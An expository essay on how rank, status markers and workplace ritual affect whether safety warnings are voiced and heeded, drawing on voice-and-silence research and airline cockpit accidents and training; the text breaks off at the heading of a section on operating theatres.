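# How rank, dress and ritual in organisations affect the reporting of safety concerns

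## How a warning travels upward, and where rank and ritual can stop it

Escalation means passing a concern up to someone with the authority to act on it. Large organisations depend on it because the staff who handle the equipment, the patients or the accounts tend to be junior, while the people who can halt the work are several levels above them. Psychologists, sociologists and management researchers have asked since at least 1950 why so many concerns never reach those people. Many of their answers involve rank, how people show it, and which meetings and ceremonies give a junior person a turn to speak.

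Suppose a kitchen assistant in her second week at a hotel opens the cold store and finds the thermometer at eleven degrees, too warm for the chicken planned for lunch. The head chef told the hotel manager yesterday that the cold store's repair had worked. The assistant knows what the reading means, but she also knows that reporting it will contradict the chef in front of his staff.

### The steps of escalation

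Her warning can fail at several points. She has to notice the reading and judge it worth reporting, since someone may just have left the door open. Then she has to speak up, and do so clearly. A busy cook can dismiss "Is the cold store maybe a bit warm?" much more easily than "The chicken has been at eleven degrees all night." Uptake is what the listener then does with the concern. He may act on it, answer it, pass it on or ignore it. If the cook has no authority to throw out the chicken, he must go to the head chef, and the steps begin again with the cook as the speaker.

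Researchers call speaking up "voice" and holding back "silence". Voice means telling someone in the organisation about a problem, doubt or idea that one could have kept to oneself. Silence means knowingly withholding such a concern, and Peng's (2026) review of research on silence also makes intention part of the definition. An assistant who never looked at the thermometer is therefore not silent. The difference matters in practice because better instruments or training may help people who notice nothing, but kinder managers will not. A warning that the listener ignores is not silence either, which matters for airline cockpits, where crews usually do speak up.

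Losses at successive levels compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning has to pass through four levels of staff, and that each level passes on 80 per cent of the warnings that deserve to go further. Only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) reach the top, even though nobody in the chain is especially timid. At 90 per cent per level, about 66 per cent arrive. For 90 per cent to arrive, each level would have to pass on more than 97 per cent.

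With the same invented numbers, removing one level while keeping the 80 per cent rate raises the share of warnings that reach the top from 41 to 51 per cent. Adding a second route helps more. If another person sends the same warning up a separate chain of four levels, the chance that at least one of the two warnings arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.41)², or about 65 per cent. This assumes that the two chains fail independently, which they will not do if everyone in both is afraid of the same director.

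Filtering out some concerns is also part of a manager's job. Some doubts are mistaken, and a director who received every doubt in a company of ten thousand people would have too many to act on. The example therefore includes only warnings that should be passed up, which are much easier to recognise after an accident than before it.

Warnings can also weaken on the way up. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several experiments and surveys from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down bad news when reporting to their superiors. People dislike giving bad news to anyone, a reluctance that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the "mum effect" in 1970. A difference in rank appears to make it stronger. Staff who hope for promotion and staff who distrust their supervisor seem to play down bad news the most, although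 Milliken and colleagues note that the evidence on this is inconsistent.

### Status, authority and manners

"Rank" covers both formal authority and status, and a person can have one without the other. Formal authority is the right, attached to a post, to make decisions and give orders. Status is the respect and influence that other people grant a person. In the hotel kitchen, the head chef has both. A pastry cook who has worked there for thirty years may have nobody under him and still settle most arguments, while a newly hired duty manager may have the right to close the kitchen but find that the cooks keep working anyway.

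An organisation can use a memo to give any employee, however junior, the authority to stop work on seeing a hazard. But the memo does little to raise the assistant's status, which affects two of the steps above: whether she thinks it is her place to speak, and whether the cook takes her seriously when she does.

In *The Nature of Deference and Demeanor* (1956), which drew on his observation of hospital psychiatric wards, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people keep differences in rank visible in everyday conduct. He used "deference" for the appreciation that one person regularly shows another, through greetings, titles, stepping aside or not asking personal questions, and "demeanour" for what people convey about themselves through dress, bearing and manner. In his account, superiors owe courtesies too, but the rules are often unequal. At the staff meetings he watched, doctors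 could swear, change the subject and sprawl in their chairs. Attendants could come and ask questions, but the others expected them to be more restrained.

Those attendants were formally allowed to speak, but only doctors could change the subject, which someone with a warning very often needs to do.

Goffman used "deference" to mean a form of courtesy. Writers on safety usually use it to mean giving way to another person's judgement because of who they are, whatever their evidence. A nurse can call a surgeon "Doctor" and flatly contradict him in the same sentence, so the courtesy does not prove that anyone has given way. Status markers are visible or audible signs of rank, such as a uniform, a title, a seat or a form of address. Much of the case against them depends on whether this courtesy makes people more likely to give way, which is an empirical question. Markers are also useful in an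 emergency because they show a stranger whom to tell.

### What scholars mean by ritual

Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, in *Studying Organizational Cultures Through Rites and Ceremonials* (1984), reserved "ritual" for standardised routines that manage people's anxieties but seldom produce practical results, which is close to the everyday sense of an empty formality. They were more interested in rites, which they defined as planned, rather dramatic events, usually with an audience, that combine several expressions of an organisation's culture. They sorted these by social effect into rites of passage, degradation, enhancement, renewal, conflict reduction and integration. A rite of renewal, such as a programme to improve how departments work together, is openly meant to repair the organisation. Trice and Beyer thought it could also reassure members that someone was dealing with a problem while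 everyone put off admitting what the problem was.

Later scholars widened the term. Islam and Zyphur (2009), in *Rituals in organizations*, brought together the scattered work on rites, rituals and ceremonies. They treated ritual as stylised social action in which a group publicly enacts its values and identity on a particular occasion. A ritual in this sense is a repeated, scripted group activity that expresses shared meaning and may also do practical work. The definition includes pre-flight briefings and launch reviews, whether or not they are useful. Smith and Stewart, in *Organizational Rituals*, add that activities can be ritual to different degrees. "Full" rituals have more of the defining features, and have them more intensely, than "ritual-like" activities, which are more frequent and less powerful. A formal launch review would presumably be closer to a full ritual than a five-minute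 meeting at the start of a shift.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan took a sceptical view of formal procedures. They argued that organisations adopt many of them because regulators, funders and the public expect them, and that having a procedure gives an organisation legitimacy whether or not it improves the work. Where the procedure and the work conflict, managers separate them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The committee meets and everyone signs the form, but staff do the job in whatever way they find practical. Inspection would expose the gap, so the organisation inspects lightly and its members assume each other's good faith. Drawing on Goffman, Meyer and Rowan described how avoidance, discretion and overlooking sustain this arrangement. Managers can therefore learn nothing from a safety review kept up for show, even when everyone involved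 is polite.

This work supports two opposite predictions about safety. One is that ritual silences people because they are expected to agree. If a chairman goes round the table and the expected word is "go", anyone who says something else spoils the occasion as well as delaying the project. In a review of theory and evidence, Stein and colleagues (2021) argue that taking part in rituals strengthens people's belief in the group's values and their wish to remain members. Erhardt and colleagues (2016) describe workplace rituals in restaurants as a way for staff to learn what conduct is acceptable. Neither claim is about safety warnings, but if both are right, a junior employee who has sat through fifty unanimous reviews has learned that unanimity is good conduct.

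The other prediction is that ritual helps by guaranteeing junior people a turn to speak. Without one, the hotel assistant has to choose her moment, interrupt a senior colleague and accept that everyone will see her as causing trouble. If the kitchen began each day with a briefing where everyone reported on their own station, reading out the temperature would be her part, and leaving it out would be a small act of concealment.

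Both predictions may hold, but for occasions that are designed differently. Much would depend on whether the junior person speaks before or after the senior one has given a view, whether the script calls for information or assent, and whether an objection has a set consequence or only causes an awkward pause. If Meyer and Rowan are right about a particular procedure, neither prediction applies, because the participants had already settled the matter elsewhere.

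### Why people keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave the best-known account of organisation-wide silence in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They proposed that employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it is futile. Staff form these beliefs largely by talking to and watching one another, so someone can believe speaking up is dangerous without ever having tried it. Morrison and Milliken attributed these beliefs to senior managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They expected silence to be most widespread where decisions are centralised and where managers differ demographically from the people below them.

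In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson used interviews and surveys to identify five rules about bosses that people follow without examining them. People assume that the boss is personally attached to current practices, that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they must not go over the boss's head, that they must not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up damages careers. The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety, because an early warning is often a suspicion that the employee cannot yet prove. These rules could also explain why employees stay silent under a kind manager. An employee who brought them from earlier jobs may never find out that the current boss would have listened.

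Edmondson's 1999 paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a belief shared by a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, meaning that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule. She studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, discussing errors and seeking feedback. All 51 teams worked within the same formal hierarchy, which suggests that psychological safety can vary a good deal between teams even when the hierarchy does not.

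Later work suggests that less silence does not necessarily mean more voice. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation between the two of only −0.15, which means they share about 2 per cent of their variation. A person either raises a particular concern or does not, but over a year the same person can raise many concerns and withhold many others. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarises research on speaking up, the evidence came from 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice and roughly 12,500 for silence.

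Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan also compared two predictors, perceived impact (the belief that speaking up will change something) and psychological safety. These correspond fairly closely to Morrison and Milliken's futility and danger. The shares below come from Psych Safety's summary.

| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the predicted variance in voice | 67% | 28% |
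| Share of the predicted variance in silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variance that the statistical model could predict, so they do not mean that safety accounts for 85 per cent of all the differences in how much people withhold. A second study followed employees for six months and showed the same pattern. How much they spoke up or stayed silent did not predict their later sense of impact or safety, which makes reverse causation less likely, though a third factor could still cause both.

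If the pattern holds for safety concerns, people should hide less when an organisation stops punishing bad news, but they may not give many more warnings until they see that a warning changes a decision. A guaranteed turn to speak would not by itself end the punishment or show staff that warnings change decisions. However, the pooled studies mostly concern ordinary working life, and warnings may be harder to give than suggestions. According to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field, proposing an improvement tends to make the speaker proud, while flagging a problem raises the speaker's anxiety. *See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, combined 49 studies specifically on speaking up about hazards, with 50,856 participants.

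*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of 84 studies covering 34,975 people, also found a difference between voice and silence. Burnout overlapped more with silence than with voice, although most of the evidence concerned emotional exhaustion alone.

None of this isolates the effect of rank. The closest general evidence comes from Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern, where Morrison and See taught, summarises the result as a link between silence and feeling that one has little power relative to others at work. But feeling powerless is not quite the same as having low status, and someone may feel powerless because a boss can dismiss them. Anyone who attributes silence to status in a case study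 has to address that possibility separately.

### The 85 per cent figure

In a 2003 study by Milliken and colleagues, 34 of 40 interviewees said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern openly with their boss or someone else senior to them. Writers often cite this result as showing that 85 per cent of employees stay silent, but the study supports a more modest claim. The interviewees all worked full time and were recruited from part-time MBA classes at one large urban university, and the 34 would include anyone who had held back even once.

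About half of the interviewees said they generally felt comfortable speaking to those above them about problems, and 23 per cent said they did not. The rest felt comfortable only with certain people or on certain subjects. Interviewees had most often kept quiet about doubts over the competence of a colleague or boss (15 people), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (14) and pay (11). Ethical or fairness issues came up in eight interviews, and physical safety was not a category.

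The interviewees' reasons for staying silent relate more directly to rank than the headline number does. Thirteen of the forty mentioned their inexperience, short service or junior position. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would make no difference, and nine feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion. Most people gave several reasons, so the counts do not show which ones kept them silent. Milliken and colleagues concluded that people were largely protecting the trust and goodwill they needed to do their jobs.

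Of the 34 who had felt unable to raise something, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were equally uncomfortable raising it. If that is typical, a second witness adds much less protection than the two-chain calculation above implies.

The number has since been repeated without its qualifications. "Prestige Tax", an appeal for survey participants on an online forum, tells junior researchers in AI safety that the study found 85 per cent of employees withholding important information from supervisors out of fear of social consequences. The number refers to 34 business students, not employees in general, and to a single occasion rather than a habit. The students also named at least eight motives.

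### Measuring what nobody said

All these figures are difficult to collect because people rarely write down what they decided not to say. A hospital ward with no incident reports this month may have had no incidents, or its nurses may have been too frightened to report them. Researchers therefore ask people, usually by questionnaire, but respondents misremember. They may also not be fully truthful, though Milliken and colleagues thought that American MBA students would if anything under-report their own silence, since they like to think of themselves as people who speak up. When the same person on the same day rates both how approachable the boss is and how often they hold back, a bad mood can affect both ratings and produce a correlation by itself.

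NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey recorded supervisors' impressions, not how many opinions went unexpressed.

Counting what people submit avoids part of the problem. *Employees Often Hesitate to Speak Up in the Workplace*, from the University of Virginia's Batten School, describes how Jieun Pai and three colleagues did this at a large American manufacturer with 3,823 technicians. The firm was relaunching an online tool for collecting ideas. Some factories put up posters stressing the value of each employee's perspective, and others put up posters stressing strong bonds between employees and managers. Ideas came from 71 technicians in the factories with the posters about bonds, compared with 45 in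 the others. In a separate experiment with 602 participants, people whose online evaluator gave reassuring feedback made twice as many suggestions as people who received neutral feedback or none.

These are records of behaviour, which are better evidence than recollection. But the submissions were ideas for improvement, which are easier to offer than a warning that the boss has made a mistake. The trial also measured only speaking up, so no one can tell how many of the roughly 3,700 technicians who sent in nothing had something to say.

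Two other methods give more direct evidence of warnings. A researcher can stage an error in a simulator, knowing what the junior person could have noticed, and watch whether he or she objects. An investigator can also work from a recording made at the time. A cockpit voice recorder preserves the first officer's words, the captain's reply and the length of the pause between them, but not any doubts they kept to themselves.

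## Airline cockpits: captains, first officers and the warnings that were not heeded

On 13 January 1982, ground staff removed the ice from an Air Florida Boeing 737 at Washington National Airport, but the aircraft then waited 45 minutes in the snow before controllers let it take off. During the wait, the first officer, who was second in command, pointed out the icicles on another aircraft, said that de-icing gave "a false feeling of security", and suggested checking the tops of the wings again. The captain, who had little experience of winter flying, answered that they would be leaving in a minute.

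During the takeoff run, a frozen sensor gave the crew a false reading of engine power. The first officer asked, "That don't seem right, does it?" and a few seconds later said it was not right. The captain said it was. The first officer disagreed again, paused for seven seconds and said, "Ah, maybe it is." The aircraft left the ground, struck a bridge and crashed into the Potomac River.

Fischer quotes this exchange, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a report to NASA that includes papers she wrote with Judith Orasanu. The NTSB found that the captain had not reacted to repeated but subtle warnings. Its recommendations on pilot training implied that the first officer should have been more assertive.

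In December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was occupied with a suspected landing-gear fault. The flight engineer, who monitored the aircraft's systems, raised the fuel state several times without result. When the captain finally remarked that they could not reach a nearby airfield, the first officer told him, "We can't make anything." The captain immediately told him to send a distress call, but the engines were already failing. In its report, the NTSB acknowledged that a captain's stature may put "subtle pressure" on a crew to conform to his way of thinking.

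Both crews noticed the danger and mentioned it, but the warnings failed at the later steps of escalation, where the speaker has to be clear and the listener has to act.

The authority gradient, which is how large the difference in authority feels between two people who work together, has a solid basis in a cockpit. According to *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, the captain is legally responsible for the aircraft, has more experience and better pay, is often much older, and decides before takeoff which pilot will fly and which will monitor. Captains also usually wear an extra stripe and sit on the left. The same article describes a simulator study from the 1970s in which captains pretended to lose consciousness as the aircraft came in to land. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control. Fear of the captain's reaction is unlikely to explain this, since an unconscious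 captain cannot punish anyone, but some first officers may have been slow to realise what had happened.

### Reading competence from rank

Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* summarises a 1998 paper by Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas, which attributed such accidents to status generalisation rather than to the personalities of overbearing captains and timid first officers. Once members of a group recognise a difference in status, they treat it as evidence of who is more competent, even at tasks unrelated to that difference. Sociologists had already described this process between men and women and between officers and enlisted personnel.

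To test whether cockpit rank works this way, Milanovich and colleagues gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues. The biographies were identical except that one man was a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability. They also rated him higher on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it seemed unrelated to flying, although senior pilots often do teach junior ones. The students were judging people on paper, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its strength between two people who have flown together all day.

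If the theory is right, rank leads both the captain and the first officer to give the first officer's doubt too little weight. The first officer would discount it by assuming that a captain who disagrees has understood the instruments. "Maybe it is" fits this explanation, but it also fits an honest change of mind by someone looking at a gauge that was wrong.

Rank is some evidence of knowledge. In 2011 the first officer of First Air flight 6560 noticed that the aircraft was drifting off course on its approach to an Arctic airport. The captain, who had flown in the region many times, attributed the readings to the nearby magnetic pole. He ignored repeated warnings and suggestions to abandon the landing, and twelve people died, including both pilots. The captain did know more about Arctic flying, but he was wrong to rely on that experience to decide where the aircraft was, because the first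 officer had better evidence of its position.

Milanovich and colleagues argued that if status generalisation is the cause, teaching first officers to be assertive will have a limited effect, because a captain may see an assertive junior as insolent and pay even less attention to what he is reporting. They cited a case in which assertiveness had increased hostility. They also pointed out that a first officer who defers to the captain will speak firmly to someone below him, so it is hard to attribute his deference to a timid personality.

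### Hints and commands

The Air Florida first officer mentioned a problem but left the captain to work out what to do about it. He never said that the aircraft had ice on its wings and should go back. To find out how common such hinting was, Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 male pilots from three large US airlines (69 captains and 88 first officers) eight written incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake. In one, the colleague at the controls is flying towards a storm 25 miles ahead. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say.

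Captains most often gave a command, such as "Turn 30° right", while first officers most often hinted, with remarks like "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a "return" is the storm's echo on the weather radar). First officers hinted about three times as often as captains, and captains gave commands about three times as often as first officers. A matched comparison of male and female pilots found the same difference by rank and none by gender, except that women more often added a reason to their requests.

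Both captains and first officers were more direct when the risk was high, but the difference between the ranks remained. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. First officers' use of what Fischer and Orasanu call crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose from 4 to only 16 per cent, and hints were still their most common choice. They hinted more when the risk was high and the captain's error was also embarrassing.

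A hint can fail because the listener takes it as small talk or hears its politeness as uncertainty. The linguist Charlotte Linde had earlier analysed crew conversations and found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect. However, when Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 other pilots to imagine having made the mistakes themselves and to rate possible corrections, captains rated hints from first officers as fairly effective and commands as less so. The rating scale probably explains part of this disagreement. It defined the best correction as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew, so a rude correction would have scored lower even if it saved the aircraft. Both ranks gave high ratings to crew obligation statements, which name the action and present it as everyone's job. Adding a reason raised the ratings further.

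These answers were written and covered only the first thing a pilot would say. A first officer whose hint fails may well follow it with something blunter. The gap between captains and first officers was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries than among the American pilots. Attitude surveys had found European cockpits to be more hierarchical than American ones, so pilots' stated beliefs about rank are evidently a poor guide to how they would phrase a correction.

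Becker, in *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, found that most serious events in commercial aviation between 2000 and 2020 happened while the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. This could be because first officers hesitate to correct captains, but captains also choose who flies and may keep the difficult landings for themselves. A 2010 study, cited in a research review reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge errors by the pilot monitoring.

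### What crew members say they keep to themselves

A cockpit voice recorder can capture a hint, but not a concern that nobody voiced. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) reports a survey of 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew at one European airline. On average, respondents said they had stayed silent in about half of the situations in which they could have spoken up about safety. HuffPost Canada reported this share of situations as a share of people, saying that 48 per cent of crew members had stayed silent at least once, which is a much milder claim.

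The results by rank below come from the blog *Speaking Up?* (2017), which reproduces the study's tables. The top row shows how often people said they spoke up, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Each of the other rows shows the percentage of each group who gave a particular reason for staying silent on an occasion they remembered. Most people gave several reasons. A purser is the chief flight attendant.

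| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they spoke up (0–100) | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Status differences | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
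| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

First officers and pursers, who work directly under the captain, rated themselves least likely to speak up. Ordinary flight attendants rank lowest but can take a concern to the purser, and they rated themselves almost twice as likely to speak up as first officers did. The captains' 87 is hard to compare with the other figures because Bienefeld and Grote defined speaking up as addressing someone of higher status, and nobody on board outranks a captain.

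The reasons given for staying silent help to separate the effect of rank from other causes. Fear of punishment was the main reason among flight attendants, and fear of losing a job can explain silence without any difference in status. First officers mentioned punishment much less often, and schedule pressure less often still. They worried most about damaging their relationship with someone they had to sit beside for hours, followed by the feeling that speaking up would change nothing. Only 11 per cent explicitly mentioned status differences. Status may still have contributed to their silence, because a first officer who assumes that the captain knows better will remember trusting the captain's judgement and would have had no reason to tick the box about status.

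*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, Bienefeld and Grote's follow-up study of 1,490 aircrew, found that lower-status members of a team felt less psychological safety, and that people who felt less safe spoke up less. Pursers, who link the cabin to the cockpit, were more likely to speak up to the pilots if they felt safe among their own cabin crew, but how safe they felt with the pilots made no measurable difference. The data come from questionnaires, so they cannot show that making people feel safer would make them speak up.

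### The handshake experiment

In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) tried to produce deference in a laboratory. Seventeen student pilots who had almost finished training looked at 50 landing scenarios and decided in each whether to continue or to go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away for another attempt. The researchers had graded the scenarios into four levels of risk. Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* describes the task in detail.

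The students first made their decisions alone. Each then met a professional captain of the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. He arrived in uniform and shook hands according to a script that the researchers had written to make the gap in status as obvious as possible. The two then acted as a crew. The student made a provisional choice, learned what the captain had chosen, and then made a final choice. The researchers had told the captain to choose to land in all but the most extreme scenarios.

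Students paired with the captain chose differently even before they knew his choice. In moderately risky scenarios they became more willing to land, which Fabre and colleagues interpret as a wish to look competent in front of a superior. In highly risky scenarios they moved further towards landing after learning that the captain wanted to land. They also took longer to make a decision when they disagreed with him than when they agreed.

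The students had rated the captain on several qualities after meeting him. Those who saw him as more authoritarian shifted further towards his choice, while ratings of his trustworthiness had almost no correlation with the shift (0.109, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With only 17 people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.4 and 0.55, so trust could matter a good deal without the effect showing up in this experiment. Psych Safety's conclusion that trust explained none of the shift is therefore too strong.

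Another difficulty is that every student decided alone first, so practice may explain some of their greater boldness in the captain's company. Practice is less likely to explain why students changed their minds within a scenario after hearing his choice. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the uniform or the handshake from those of the captain's job title and experience, because every student encountered them all together. The study does support the claim that a status gap made very large and very visible can make a beginner more likely to choose a riskier landing, even when the captain has no power over the beginner's career.

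Real first officers have a formal power that ought to counteract this. In an article for The Conversation, one of the researchers writes that a crew must go around if either pilot calls for it, whatever that pilot's rank, but that first officers still make the call less often than captains do.

### What 172 cockpit recordings contain

People answering surveys or landing a simulator do not face the fear of dying, so Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied transcripts of real accidents in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. They collected 172 usable English transcripts from 1962 to 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries and 11,001 deaths. They analysed 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers, a turn being everything one person says before someone else speaks.

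Research assistants marked a speaking turn as "safety voice" if the speaker raised a potentially dangerous situation or expressed concern. Routine checklist items did not count. They then scored how others responded in the next three turns. Disagreement scored −1, no response 0, spoken agreement 1 and immediate action 2. Noort and colleagues compared their coders' work on two transcripts containing 291 turns and found good agreement on what counted as safety voice (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

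Somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One exception was Air India flight 182, which a bomb destroyed, so the crew may have had nothing to warn about. On average, about 14 per cent of speaking turns contained a warning. Most responses were favourable, but in 33 accidents crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected a colleague's warnings. Aboard Kalitta flight 808, for example, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a light that marked the approach to the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Rank may have had little to do with how they responded, because a captain searching for a light can miss a warning from anyone.

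The scoring of responses has some odd consequences. A captain who listens to a concern, checks it and correctly explains that all is well gets −1, a worse score than for ignoring it. The exchange in which the captain of United 173 ordered the distress call counts as immediate action, the best possible response, although the flight engineer's earlier warnings about fuel had achieved nothing. The scale is useful for measuring the immediate response to a warning, but a warning that comes too late can still score well.

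Noort and colleagues also compared the transcripts with national scores for "power distance", a measure by the psychologist Geert Hofstede of how far people in a country accept unequal power. When a country scored 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that a given speaking turn by a junior crew member contained a warning were about a third lower. Captains in high-scoring countries voiced concerns more often. Power distance did not predict how well crews listened to their juniors, so more frequent dismissal by captains during the flight apparently does not explain why juniors in those countries spoke up less. The scores are for the country where the airline is registered, and some of the pilots will have come from elsewhere.

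Noort and colleagues report that crews paid less attention to juniors than to captains. This would be the most direct evidence on rank, but the printed statistics are inconsistent. The test value (F = 1.345, with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a probability of about 0.25, but the paper prints 0.002. One of the numbers is presumably a misprint, which someone could check against the published data.

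### Whether the recordings contradict the survey

Crew members say they stay silent half the time, yet somebody spoke up in all but two of the recorded accidents. Noort and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the common belief that accidents happen because people do not speak up, and they contrast their result with an earlier estimate that people raise only about 44 per cent of their concerns. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier estimate measures the share of concerns that people raise, while the newer result counts accidents in which anyone raised at least one.

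First officers in the survey said they spoke up about 31 per cent of the time. If a first officer noticed ten separate problems during an accident and had an independent 31 per cent chance of raising each one, the chance that he would mention at least one would be 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 98 per cent. The captain's remarks in the transcripts also count, which pushes the figure higher. Crews who withheld most of their concerns would therefore look almost exactly like the crews on the recordings.

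The situations differ too. The survey covered whole careers, so most of the problems people let pass would have been minor, and most of the flights landed safely. Someone who says nothing about a slightly fast approach on a clear day may shout when the ground is unexpectedly close. Noort and colleagues expected people to speak up more in extreme danger, and Fischer and Orasanu's pilots did become more direct as the risk increased.

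Noort and colleagues also count hints in the transcripts as voice. One example is the first officer of TWA flight 514, who complained that he hated "the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave him a headache. The captain did not respond, and the aircraft crashed after flying at an unsafe altitude. By this standard the Air Florida first officer spoke up several times. He died in the crash, so we cannot know whether he would have counted those remarks as speaking up if asked in a questionnaire.

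The biggest obstacle to concluding that speaking up does not help is that the sample contains only warnings that failed. When a first officer's warning prevents a crash, there is no accident transcript to study. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that airlines closely guard recordings of normal flights and near misses, and that without them nobody can calculate how often a warning works.

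Cockpit microphones also do not record people outside the cockpit. Air Ontario flight 1363 took off from Dryden, Canada, with snow on its wings. Passengers, the flight attendants and two of the airline's captains travelling as passengers had all noticed the snow before take-off, according to AeroSafety World (2012). The official inquiry examined why the two flight attendants had been reluctant to pass the passengers' worries to the pilots.

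Korean Air cargo flight 8509 shows how easily people assume a motive for silence. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* states that the first officer noticed his domineering captain's error and did nothing "for fear of reprisal". He could not have told anyone about that fear, because the aircraft crashed less than a minute after takeoff and killed everyone aboard. Somebody in the cockpit did raise a hazard, since the flight is among Noort and colleagues' 172 accidents and is not one of the two in which nobody did.

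### Crew resource management

According to *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment*, NASA researchers had found by the late 1970s that several US jet accidents involved failures of leadership, communication and coordination. In the early 1980s, airlines began introducing crew resource management (CRM), which is training in how a crew divides work, shares information and corrects mistakes. Surgeons later borrowed parts of it.

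The most important part for someone with a warning is a script. In the version that *Speaking Up?* gives, the first officer begins with "Captain, I'm concerned about…", moves on to "I'm uncomfortable with…" if that fails, and finally states that the situation is unsafe. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer has to take control of the aircraft. Captains also follow a script, in which they brief the crew at the start of a flight and ask them to point out anything that looks wrong.

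This ritual has a practical purpose and addresses several of the problems above. The fixed phrases are harder to mistake for small talk than a remark about icicles. They also make a challenge less personal, because the captain has learned the same words and can hear them as procedure. The last step gives an ignored warning a definite consequence. But the script cannot make a first officer sure of his own concern, and one who has just told himself "maybe it is" has no reason to move on to the second sentence.

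The evidence that CRM changed crews' behaviour is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the accident transcripts, the share of turns containing a warning fell after about 1981, the opposite of what Noort and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that captains had begun to listen sooner, so first officers no longer needed to repeat themselves, or that warnings were now preventing accidents that would otherwise have entered the dataset. Longer transcripts with more routine talk would also lower the share. They report that listening improved after 1981, which would support their first explanation, but the statistics printed for that result are inconsistent, as they are for junior crew. The test value implies a probability of about 0.2, while the paper gives less than 0.001. The changes over time were mostly confined to airlines from countries with low power distance. Airlines also adopted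 CRM at different times, so a single cut-off year is a crude test of its effect.

*Speaking Up?* also repeats a popular claim that CRM reduced South Korean airlines' once-high crash rate to the level of countries with low power distance. The claim is based on comparing two periods, so other changes the airlines made in those years could explain some or all of the improvement.

None of these sources describes a trial comparing crews who received CRM training with similar crews who did not. They do show that crew members continued to withhold concerns after the training was introduced. Bienefeld and Grote's respondents, who reported withholding half their concerns, worked in an industry that had been teaching CRM for decades. A writer for the Flight Safety Foundation criticises the safety model now taught alongside CRM for assuming that pilots always speak up and admit mistakes, because the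 writer's own research found that they do not always do so. In another recent study, most pilots said that captains set the tone of the flight deck, and most also said that as first officers they had held back safety information or met with a silencing response when they shared it.

Few people in aviation propose to solve this by abolishing the captain. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* credits clear command with the successful ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009, and notes that two first officers were at the controls when the Rio–Paris flight crashed. These cases illustrate the danger of having nobody clearly in charge when there are only minutes to act, but two well-chosen examples do not establish the best authority gradient.

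Recent interviews with 19 first officers in Turkey suggest that the training leaves some reasons for silence in place. Some were social reasons that a better captain could remove, such as the captain's manner, fear of a negative label and a sense that speaking up would be futile. Others were the first officers' own shaky knowledge of the rules and their reliance on the captain's experience. A first officer in that position may notice something, assume that the captain has a reason for it and let it go, without being afraid of the captain at all.

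## Operating theatres: names on caps, white coats and the safety checklist

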